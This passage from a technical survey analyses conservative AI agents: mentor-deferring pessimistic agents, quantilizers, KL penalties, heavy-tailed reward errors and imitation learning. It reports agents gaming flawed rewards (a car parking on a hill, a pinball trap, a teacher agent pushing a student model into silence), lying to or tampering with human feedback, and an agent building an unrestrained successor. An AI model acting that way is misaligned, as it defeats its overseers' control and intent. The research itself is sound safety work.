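| 50 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻³³ |

A prior of 0.5 on the exact truth is also generous. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, so that the agent starts with a high probability on the truth. This removes models that have made bad predictions, but it doesn't raise c_E, because the mentor avoids E during this period and the altered copy predicts everything as well as the truth.

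The guarantee can fail only if the truth's probability falls too far, and this one condition covers every event with the same c_E or a higher one. In the 20-bit case, the agent therefore has a 99% chance of never being the first to cause any of these events, and the 1% risk doesn't add up from one event to the next.

### Doing better than a coin-tossing mentor

Cohen and Hutter give a simple case in which the agent does not become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. They prove that, for any β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half.

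An observer could use this to tell the agent from the mentor. If the observer compares a fair coin with one slightly biased towards heads, the agent's choices will eventually make the observer 99% sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that sure. Raising β therefore makes the agent avoid unprecedented events without making it imitate the mentor, and in this example not imitating the mentor is an advantage.

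The same case shows a gap in the protection. A simple program can detect when the observer reaches 99% certainty, so a very pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to cause that event. Yet the event happens with probability 1, so the mentor must usually take the last step. The agent's choices bring the record close to the 99% threshold, and one of the mentor's ordinary tosses then takes it over.

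The assumption that the mentor never causes a disaster is therefore stronger than it seems. A plant operator who never causes accidents in a normal plant might cause a fire with a routine adjustment after the software has spent months changing the plant in small, familiar steps. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* raises this problem for its own mentors, who inherit the consequences of other policies' actions.

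### What the theorem requires

The true environment must be in the agent's set of world-models. Cohen and Hutter include every environment that a program can simulate within chosen limits on time and memory. Generous limits make the assumption easier to accept but slow the agent down. Kosoy's objection applies here, because an agent that is part of the world can't simulate all of it.

E must also be easy to detect. The altered copy has to check for E at every step while staying within the limits on the whole simulation, so each check can use only a small share of the time. If the agent's models can take any polynomial amount of time, the theorem covers events that a program can check in polynomial time.

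Delayed effects are harder to cover. Suppose the software orders a hot run and the next sensor reading shows a burst valve. Once the burst appears in the history, the agent can no longer avoid it. The agent has to avoid "choosing an action that will probably burst a valve". This also counts as an event, and it happens at the moment of choice, but a program that detects it has to predict the plant's future. Such a program may be much longer than one that only detects a burst, which lowers c_E, and it may exceed the time limit.

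An agent can sometimes avoid a harm by avoiding a simpler event that must happen first. For example, if a valve can burst only after a first hot run, an agent that won't order that run can't burst a valve. This doesn't help when the harm comes from familiar actions in an unfamiliar combination that is hard to describe.

Protection also ends once there is a precedent. If the mentor runs the reactor hot and the rewards continue, the observations rule out the copy of the world-model that predicted otherwise. Each later hot run is still a new event, but a model in which the rewards stop only on the thousandth run takes extra bits to describe, which makes it less plausible. The agent can therefore become less cautious even if the mentor was merely lucky and never showed that running hot is safe.

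Finally, no one can run the exact agent. Even the approximate algorithm examines every possible history up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.1, the horizon is 230 steps. If each step has only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8²³⁰ histories, or more than 10²⁰⁷.

### Whether a safe setting leaves a useful agent

The strongest doubt about the design is that a β high enough to make the agent safe may leave it unable to do much. Impact penalties have the same problem. Both methods try to prevent harm without knowing what people value, so they must be strict enough to stop every catastrophe yet lenient enough to allow the changes people want.

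The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. At the 20-bit setting, the agent will probably never be the first to do anything that fits in a 20-bit description. If no operator has ever run the plant at a more efficient pressure, the software will leave that step to the mentor. If the mentor isn't capable of such an improvement, the agent will probably never make it either.

The performance theorem limits the loss in performance, because the agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor at any β below 1. But Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that an imitation learner could be expected to do this too. The case for their agent depends on it doing significantly better than some mentors, and they have only informal arguments that it would do so in complicated environments.

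Their main argument concerns an agent that is 99% pessimistic, which can exploit a pattern if the evidence makes it 99% likely to be real. They ask how often people overlook such patterns and answer, hesitantly, "very often". That seems right, but the safety calculation above required a β of about 99.9999995%. The relevant question is then how often people overlook patterns with less than a 5 in a billion chance of being a coincidence, which is about the chance of getting 28 heads in a row.

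Evidence that strong isn't rare where data are plentiful, since twenty-eight observations that are each twice as likely under one model as under another provide it. The agent could therefore become very good at choosing among familiar actions, for example by finding which of the usual temperatures is best for each hour of the day. But observations from familiar actions can't help it with unfamiliar ones, because the altered copies predict those observations perfectly. An agent at this setting could beat its mentor through better judgement about known options, but probably not by inventing new ones.

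### A simpler agent with a rate

Cohen returned to the problem with Aram Ebtekar in *Golden Handcuffs*. Their agent believes that rewards can fall as low as −L, although real rewards stay between 0 and 1. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times so that the agent can learn.

Ebtekar and Cohen describe the 2020 agent as more complicated than theirs, both in how it decides when to defer and in how it takes the worst case over world-models instead of just widening the range of rewards. They also obtain stronger results. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects E and C is a constant, their agent never causes E before a mentor does. This holds with certainty, and the required L doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment. They also prove that, over the first T steps, the number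 of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε) for any positive ε.

Caution is still expensive. Let K + C be 20, the discount factor 0.99 and the prior probability of the truth 0.5. L is then about a million, and the bound on the expected number of safety takeovers is

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)),

or about 73 million. The random takeovers also become rare only slowly. At step one million, the agent has a 1% chance at each free step of handing over control for the next 230 steps, so a mentor would be in charge about 70% of the time. By step one trillion, this falls to about 4%.

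Like its predecessor, the agent isn't computable, and it avoids harmless novelty along with the dangerous kind. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that it might build a successor without the same restraints, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Other researchers have kept the mentor and dropped the enormous set of world-models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe then. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, so even a tiny risk is unacceptable if it recurs.

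They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Avoiding both outcomes requires some assumption about the mentor. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in a problem where catastrophes are impossible, their algorithm brings both its regret and its rate of asking towards 0. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set, but a countable set can be too rich to guarantee any speed of learning.

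*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments where some mistakes are permanent. The agent mostly follows an algorithm that works well when there are no catastrophes, and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Both its regret and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than the number of steps. The proof requires that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. This is a more practical assumption than a prior over all computable worlds, but designers need a measure of similarity that doesn't treat a dangerous situation as a familiar one.

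### Pessimism in a learned model

A working version of either of Cohen's agents would probably replace the ideal Bayesian predictor with a trained neural network. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies what happens to the guarantees. Let η be the network's average excess error in training, measured in bits. For a policy with returns between 0 and 1, the network's estimate of the policy's value differs from the ideal one by at most

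δ + √((ln 2 / 2) · c · η).

Here c is the analyst's chosen limit on how much more common a situation can be under the new policy than in training, and δ is the probability that the policy enters a situation that exceeds this limit. With an η of 0.001 bits, a c of 100 and a δ of 0.01, the estimate could be wrong by up to about 0.2.

An error of that size might not matter for ordinary planning, but it could matter a lot for deferral. In a finite-horizon version of the *Golden Handcuffs* agent with L at about a million, returns range over a million points, and the error grows in proportion. Even with δ at 0, the formula keeps the estimate within 1 point of the ideal value only if c · η is below about 3 in a trillion. Suwandi derives a more cautious threshold, with which the agent never misses a deferral the ideal agent would have made, though it would presumably defer more often. A counterexample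 in the same paper shows that deferring when the ideal agent would doesn't guarantee avoiding the same events.

Unprecedented events are the hardest case, because ordinary training never tests what the network predicts about them. Suwandi gives an example in which the training data contain only a safe action. The network predicts that action perfectly, so its training error is 0, but it can be badly wrong about the other action. In the example its prediction is too pessimistic, but it could as easily have been too optimistic. The ideal agent is cautious because of what its altered copies predict after E. A network trained on data without E could reproduce those data perfectly without learning that caution.

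### An adversary that learns the model

*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post by Cohen, proposes using an adversary to train an agent to be cautious. The adversary learns a world-model from the agent's data. This model must fit the data almost as well as the best available model, but within that limit the adversary tries to give the agent low rewards. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. Allowing that model a worse fit makes the agent more pessimistic, much as raising β does.

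The post applies this to lying. If the training data contain many lies, all of them punished, the data fit both a model in which the agent loses reward for every lie and one in which it loses reward only for lies that people detect. Even if the second is more likely, the adversary can choose the first, so the agent learns not to lie. The agent can also try subtle new lies inside the adversary's model and be punished for them there, so its training experience includes those lies too. The same argument applies to tampering with human feedback.

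This is a proposal without experiments. It assumes that the adversary finds the damaging model, which neural-network training does not guarantee. It also assumes that designers can collect data in which every lie was punished. If some successful lies earned rewards, the model that punishes all lies would fit the data less well, and the adversary might not have enough leeway to choose it.

Cohen accepts that an adversary with too much leeway could find a plausible way for every action to end badly, which would leave the agent unable to act. More training data would help, because the adversary's model would have to fit the evidence that some actions have turned out well. He also suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, while using ordinary probabilities for whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

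Selective pessimism would make the agent much more useful, but it gives up the 2020 theorem's coverage of failures that nobody has thought to describe. If designers choose the questions, the agent gives any danger outside those questions only its ordinary probability, and it may again run the reactor hot. The approach suits known problems such as lying, for which designers can collect examples, better than unknown ones.

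The post's last defence is that too much pessimism would be a "graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one". This is true when a mentor can step in for an agent that won't act, but less so in an emergency that develops too fast for the mentor to respond, such as a runaway reaction that only an unprecedented action could stop.

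## Staying close to a trusted policy

Cohen and Hutter's agent calls on its mentor while it works. Designers can also record in advance what people do in a job, or train a model to predict it, and then keep the agent close to this trusted behaviour while it pursues its reward. They hope that people's ordinary conduct already avoids harms that the reward doesn't penalise.

The two main ways to measure closeness to a trusted policy give very different protection against rare disasters. A quantilizer limits the ratio between the agent's probability of taking any action and the trusted policy's probability of taking it. A KL penalty grows with the average logarithm of that ratio.

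### Choosing at random from the best trusted actions

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem through the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's actions by expected proxy reward. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted policy's behaviour, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the trusted policy takes it. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the trusted policy. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions the trusted policy might take.

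Suppose the plant's operators use 1,000 different settings equally often. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 picks at random from the 100 settings with the highest expected output, so it uses each of them ten times as often as the operators do. In general, if π₀(a) is the trusted policy's probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's,

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the hidden loss from action a, meaning harm that the proxy reward leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all actions gives

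Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden loss is therefore at most the trusted policy's divided by q. If one of the 1,000 settings causes a hidden loss of 1,000, the operators lose 1 on average. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 loses 10 on average if that setting is among its top hundred and nothing if it isn't. A maximiser that ranks the setting first loses 1,000 every time. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which setting is dangerous or why.

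### The best guarantee against an unknown loss

Quantilizing is also the solution to a worst-case problem. Suppose the designers know only that the trusted policy's average hidden loss is at most k. For any other policy, let t be the largest ratio between its probability of an action and the trusted policy's. An adversary can put all the hidden loss on the action a with that ratio. If the loss on a is k/π₀(a), the trusted policy's average loss is k and the other policy's is t · k. If the other policy ever takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, its worst-case loss has no limit.

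The guarantee against hidden loss therefore depends only on t. For a given t, a policy earns the most proxy reward by starting with the actions that have the highest proxy reward and taking each one t times as often as the trusted policy does, until the probabilities add up to 1. That policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

Quantilizing is a worst-case rule over every loss function compatible with the trusted policy's record. Designers don't have to list these functions, which makes quantilizers attractive when they can't say what they have left out.

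The designers still have to choose q. Suppose the trusted actions have proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100. A quantilizer earns 100 − 50q on average, so its guaranteed total is

100 − 50q − k/q.

When k is 1, imitation guarantees 49, a q of 0.1 guarantees 85, and a q of 0.001 guarantees only about −900. The best q is about 0.14, which guarantees 85.9. When k is 50 or more, imitation is best. Because the best choice depends on k, the designers need at least a rough estimate of how much hidden harm the trusted policy does.

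### When to quantilize, imitate or optimise

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers the case where hidden effects can also be good. In Carey's "robust reward problem", the true reward is the explicit reward plus an unknown implicit reward, and the trusted policy's average implicit reward must be at least −k. Carey reasons that good teachers may leave something out of their instructions only if they show it in their demonstrations.

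Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on the range of the implicit reward. The last column continues the example above, with k = 1.

| Possible implicit reward of an action | Best strategy | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss, but no gain | Quantilize | 85.9 |
| A loss of at most 20, or any gain | Optimise | 80 |
| A loss of at most 1,000, or any gain | Imitate | 49 |
| Any loss or gain | Imitate | 49 |

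Optimising is best when the worst possible hidden loss is small compared with what the agent gains by departing from the demonstrations. If hidden gains have no limit, one can infer little about the trusted policy's harms from its average, because a huge benefit from one action could offset a huge harm from another. A quantilizer might then keep the harmful action and drop the beneficial one.

Even modest hidden gains weaken the guarantee. If an action's implicit reward can be as high as g, the most that a quantilizer can lose rises from k/q to

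k/q + g · (1 − q)/q.

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, a g of 5 raises the limit from 10 to 55. The plant's operators might spend most of their time on inspections that add nothing to output but prevent leaks. A quantilizer that selects for output would do fewer inspections. Much of what people do serves purposes that nobody has written down, so the assumption that hidden effects are never good seriously weakens the case for quantilizers.

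Carey also explains why adding a bonus for imitation to the reward doesn't give the same protection. If actions vary continuously, like the temperature of a reactor, the trusted policy has zero probability of choosing any exact value. An agent that always picks the single value with the highest total of reward and imitation bonus therefore has no limit on its hidden loss.

### Three games with the wrong score

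Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games. In Mountain Car, the agent was supposed to drive over a hill to a finish line, but the proxy reward measured how far right the car was. An agent that maximised this reward stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In Hopper, the agent was supposed to make a robot travel forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until the robot fell over. In Video Pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely, which the true reward penalised.

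The imitators and quantilizers learned from 901 recorded human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three games. In Hopper, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 also did much better than imitation, but those with a larger q did not. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it says that quantilization outperformed the baselines.

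The results also don't match the theory. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games in which the implicit reward can't be positive, so the guarantee applies only there, but quantilizing did best in Hopper. One possible reason is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 attempts is about four. Another is that the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's were neural networks trained to copy the selected attempts. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't clearly raise even the explicit reward, which suggests that the networks copied those attempts poorly.

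### Many small decisions

An agent that acts repeatedly can quantilize each action or its whole plan, but only quantilizing the whole plan protects it from dangerous combinations of actions. Suppose the operators run the plant hot on one day in ten, chosen at random, and a valve bursts after ten hot days in a row. The operators have a one in 10 billion chance of running the plant hot throughout any given ten-day period. If software with a q of 0.1 quantilizes each day separately and hot days have the highest output, it runs the plant hot every day and bursts the valve.

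If the software instead quantilizes ten-day plans, the chance of ten hot days is at most one in a billion. But it loses much of the benefit of running hot, because it does so on only about 2.8 days in ten on average. Quantilizing day by day is safe enough if the hidden losses add up and one day's action doesn't affect the next day's losses. But the designers have to know that both conditions hold, and they know less about hidden losses than about any others.

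Building a quantilizer can also be difficult. The simplest approximation is to have a model of the trusted policy propose ten actions, then take the one with the highest proxy reward. No action becomes more than ten times as likely this way, because it must be among the ten proposals to be chosen. But a cap of a million would require a million proposals for each decision. A designer would prefer to train an agent directly to behave like a quantilizer, but how to do so is an open problem, as Forethought told a newsletter reader.

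### An average instead of a cap

The KL penalty is much easier to use and far more common. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a base model trained to predict text, learn a proxy reward from people's judgements of its answers, and then train the model to maximise

E[proxy reward] − λ · KL(π, π₀),

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the base model and λ is the price per nat. The best policy is

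π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ)/Z,

where r(a) is the proxy reward of action a and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the trusted policy takes a certain action with a probability of one in a million, and the agent takes it half the time. The KL divergence is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999999),

or about 6.2 nats. The agent has made the action 500,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of that ratio is only about 13, and the agent pays it only half the time. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 can't take the action with a probability above one in 100,000.

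If the action causes a hidden harm of 1 million, the expected loss is 1 for the trusted policy, at most 10 for the quantilizer, and 500,000 for the other agent. An agent with a KL penalty will depart this far from the trusted policy once the action's proxy reward is about 13.8λ higher than that of the alternatives.

The same contrast holds when the two policies are equally far from the trusted policy. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A different policy with the same divergence could take the one-in-a-million action about 20% of the time. To guarantee the quantilizer's cap of one in 100,000 on that action, a limit on KL divergence would have to be about 0.000014 nats, which would leave the agent almost no room to improve on the trusted policy.

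The quantilizer and the KL penalty guard against hidden losses of very different sizes. If the trusted policy's expected loss is 1, the adversary that the quantilizer guards against can assign a loss of 1 million to an action the trusted policy takes with probability one in a million. The adversary that Brekelmans and colleagues found for the KL penalty can lower that action's reward by only 13.8λ.

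KL penalties still have an advantage over some other measures of distance. If the trusted policy never takes an action, any policy that does has infinite KL divergence from it, so no finite budget allows the action. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability a policy has moved. A limit of 0.1 lets an agent move 10% of its probability to an action the trusted policy never takes. The paper proves that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward.

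### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also fail when large errors in the proxy reward are not rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

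Suppose an agent wants to raise its average proxy reward by about 10. It can do so by getting rewards above t with a probability of 10/t. The cost depends on how often the base policy already gets such rewards:

| Threshold t | Probability the agent needs | Cost if the base policy's probability is 1/t³ | Cost if it is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

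With the heavy tail, the agent can get the same gain with less and less divergence from the trusted policy by seeking rarer and more extreme errors, whereas with the lighter tail the divergence required stays at about 10 nats.

If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility isn't, these policies end up with a true utility no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. If a hazardous plant's true losses are heavy-tailed, the result is worse than no improvement, because the same construction yields policies that are almost identical to the base policy by KL divergence but have enormous expected losses.

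Heavy-tailed errors can also undo the benefit of a quantilizer. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among outcomes with a proxy reward above some threshold. This agent is a quantilizer, and its q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's expected utility falls back to the trusted policy's average as q approaches 0. This happens because almost all the highest-scoring outcomes then get their high scores from error.

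Light-tailed errors are much less harmful. If they are also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, lowering the penalty per nat of divergence can raise expected utility as far as the designers like. To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. In one test, they scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat and found that the rewards were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable under the trusted policy that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats, and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

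This is reassuring about those two models, although a search can cover only a tiny part of the possible texts. But earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that too much training on a proxy reward lowers true performance, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of true utility, but its errors are large for mediocre outcomes and zero for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre outcomes, even though the tails are light.

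A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can remove important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward to a fixed range, the agent receives the same reward for any loss beyond that range, however large.

Later work on training language models offers another way to bound the reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces an answer's reward with its quantile among the base model's answers, so an answer that beats 90% of them gets 0.9. It then trains the model with an ordinary KL penalty. The method wasn't designed to guard against disasters, but the formula for the best policy implies a useful cap. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than

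1/(λ · (1 − e^(−1/λ)))

times as likely as under the base model. With λ at 0.1, the cap is almost exactly 10, the same as for a quantilizer with a q of 0.1. The quantilizer still gets more reward for the same cap, as Taylor's result requires. Its average answer is at the 95th percentile, compared with the 90th for the KL penalty.

So the KL penalty's weakness against rare actions comes partly from the rewards that designers combine it with. An arbitrarily high proxy reward can outweigh any penalty per nat, but a quantile can't, because it is never above 1.

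### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

These comparisons assume that π₀ is the trusted policy itself. In practice, π₀ is usually a model trained to imitate people, and a small imitation error can remove the protection.

Suppose the plant's operators never run the reactor hot, but there isn't enough data to rule it out, so a model of them gives it a probability of 0.001. The KL divergence from the operators to the model is only about 0.001 nats, so by this measure the model is an excellent imitation. If an agent copies the model exactly, the KL divergence from the agent to the model is zero, but the divergence from the agent to the operators is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what they never do. Imitation learning makes the divergence from the operators to the model small, but a designer who wants safety needs the divergence from the agent to the operators to be small.

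Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might predict the trusted humans and gives shorter programs more weight. After an event E happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and stays within a bounded KL divergence from the imitator. Over the rest of the agent's life, that divergence is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe E, the reward function, a search procedure and one other number related to the target reward.

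The proof uses the same device as Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, with the opposite effect. Adding a few lines to any program that predicts the trusted humans gives an altered copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the humans will maximise the reward. If the extra lines take 120 bits, the imitator gives the altered copies at least 2⁻¹²⁰ times as much weight as the originals until E happens.

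The agent can exploit that tiny weight. Switching to maximising the reward incurs a penalty of about 120 bits, or 83 nats. After that, the altered copies predict the agent's behaviour perfectly, so the penalty stops growing. If the agent is allowed an average of 0.01 nats per action, it has 100 nats over 10,000 actions, which is enough to make the switch. The result holds however safely the humans behaved. Altered copies of the world make unprecedented events look dangerous to Cohen and Hutter's agent, whereas altered copies of the humans make almost any behaviour after such an event look possible to the imitator.

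More training data would hardly help. It turns some simple events into precedents, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions even after training on enormous datasets.

A quantilizer that chooses its whole course of action fares better. With a q of 0.1, it can make the reward-maximising behaviour at most ten times as likely as the imitator does, and ten times 2⁻¹²⁰ is still negligible. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately lacks this protection over its lifetime, for the same reason that the plant software ended up with ten hot days in a row.

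### A teacher who stops talking

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and was also the teacher's base policy. The agent's reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, which a separate model scored from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

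The researchers first applied a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence, as developers usually do, but couldn't find a penalty size that worked. Either the agent discovered a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. The researchers then built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over a whole conversation of 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

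With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a long exchange of silences earned a steady reward. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the pattern. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent could continue using very little more of the budget. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success.

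GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Preferred as "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% against 88.7% | 4.0% against 96.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% against 84.7% | 29.0% against 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% against 82.3% | 14.3% against 85.7% |

Ten nats correspond to a ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably further from real human behaviour than from the model of that behaviour, as the theory predicts.

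When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was unchanged, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the average KL divergence per token fell. Developers who watch only the per-token average could miss such a change, so Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use a small budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't establish that the best policies for a flawed reward are generally simple, because silence happened to be both simple and rewarding here. The harm was mild, and the evidence comes from seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

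### Imitators that are too sure of themselves

A trained imitator can also fail in the opposite direction. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks that copy experts at tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks predict a normal distribution of actions for each situation. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the predicted spread shrinks almost to nothing around what may be a poor guess, when it should be wide to reflect uncertainty about what the expert would do.

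The KL penalty then becomes very large. Suppose the agent's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their mean is 0.5 away from the imitator's. If the imitator's standard deviation is 0.5, the KL divergence is about 1.6 nats, but if it is 0.01, the divergence is about 1,300 nats. A penalty this large either forces the agent to copy the imitator's guess or makes training unstable. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and their agents learned much better.

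This remedy can make the agent less safe. An imitator that is unsure in unfamiliar situations leaves the agent free to try new actions there, which helps a robot learn to open a door. Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns this freedom, which a more capable agent could use to maximise a flawed reward. An overconfident imitator restrains the agent, but it does so by holding the agent to a guess that may be dangerous. Neither kind of imitator gives good guidance in situations the trusted people never faced, where it is sensible to ask them.

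### An imitator that takes the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps several models of a trusted demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to decide.

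Suppose under one plausible model, the plant's operators run the reactor hot 10% of the time and steady 90%, while under another they always run it steady. Across the two models, the lowest probabilities are 0 for hot and 0.9 for steady. The imitator therefore runs the reactor steady 90% of the time, asks an operator the other 10%, and never chooses a hot run itself.

The designers set a number α that determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true model's prior probability, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prior is one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of dropping the true model, this guarantee requires α to be below one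 in 100 million.

As long as the true model is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* uses this fact to fix the KL penalty. If a policy's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is within a given limit, its KL divergence from the real demonstrator is too. So a policy with a finite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator can't do anything the demonstrator would never do, whereas a policy with a finite KL divergence from a Bayesian imitator might.

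The KL penalty's original weakness remains after this repair. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a disastrous action, a budget of 6.2 nats may still let the agent take it half the time. But the same inequality would also work for a quantilizer. If the quantilizer used the pessimistic imitator as its base, it could never take an action more than 1/q times as often as the real demonstrator, so it would keep Taylor's limit on hidden loss.

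Another drawback is that the imitator has to ask for help, but it does so less and less often, because the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite. In a toy example, it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, each of whom would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. It began with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or in roughly 4% of the cases where a client needed a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs.

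That example is small enough to calculate exactly. For realistic tasks, nobody has a tractable version of the pessimistic imitator, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it as a base for a language model. They suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might stand in for the set of plausible imitators. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. If every model in it wrongly expects the operators to run the reactor hot, even the lowest probability they give will be too high. They also accept that any agent held close to human behaviour may give up some of what a superhuman agent could achieve.

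## Pessimism about learned models and learned rewards

An ensemble can represent a set of plausible worlds or rewards, as well as a set of plausible imitators. To combine its estimates into one score, designers can take the lowest, which is a worst-case rule, or take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement. Researchers have tried both on the same tasks, mostly to stop agents from exploiting errors in a learned reward.

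### A reward that leaves out lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with the example of a designer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. When the robot later meets lava, the reward gives it no reason to go round.

Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. A path's true reward is w · φ, where φ lists the path's features, such as the number of tiles of each terrain, and w gives the weight of each feature. They assume that a designer with true weights w chooses the written weights with a probability proportional to

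exp(β · w · φ̃),

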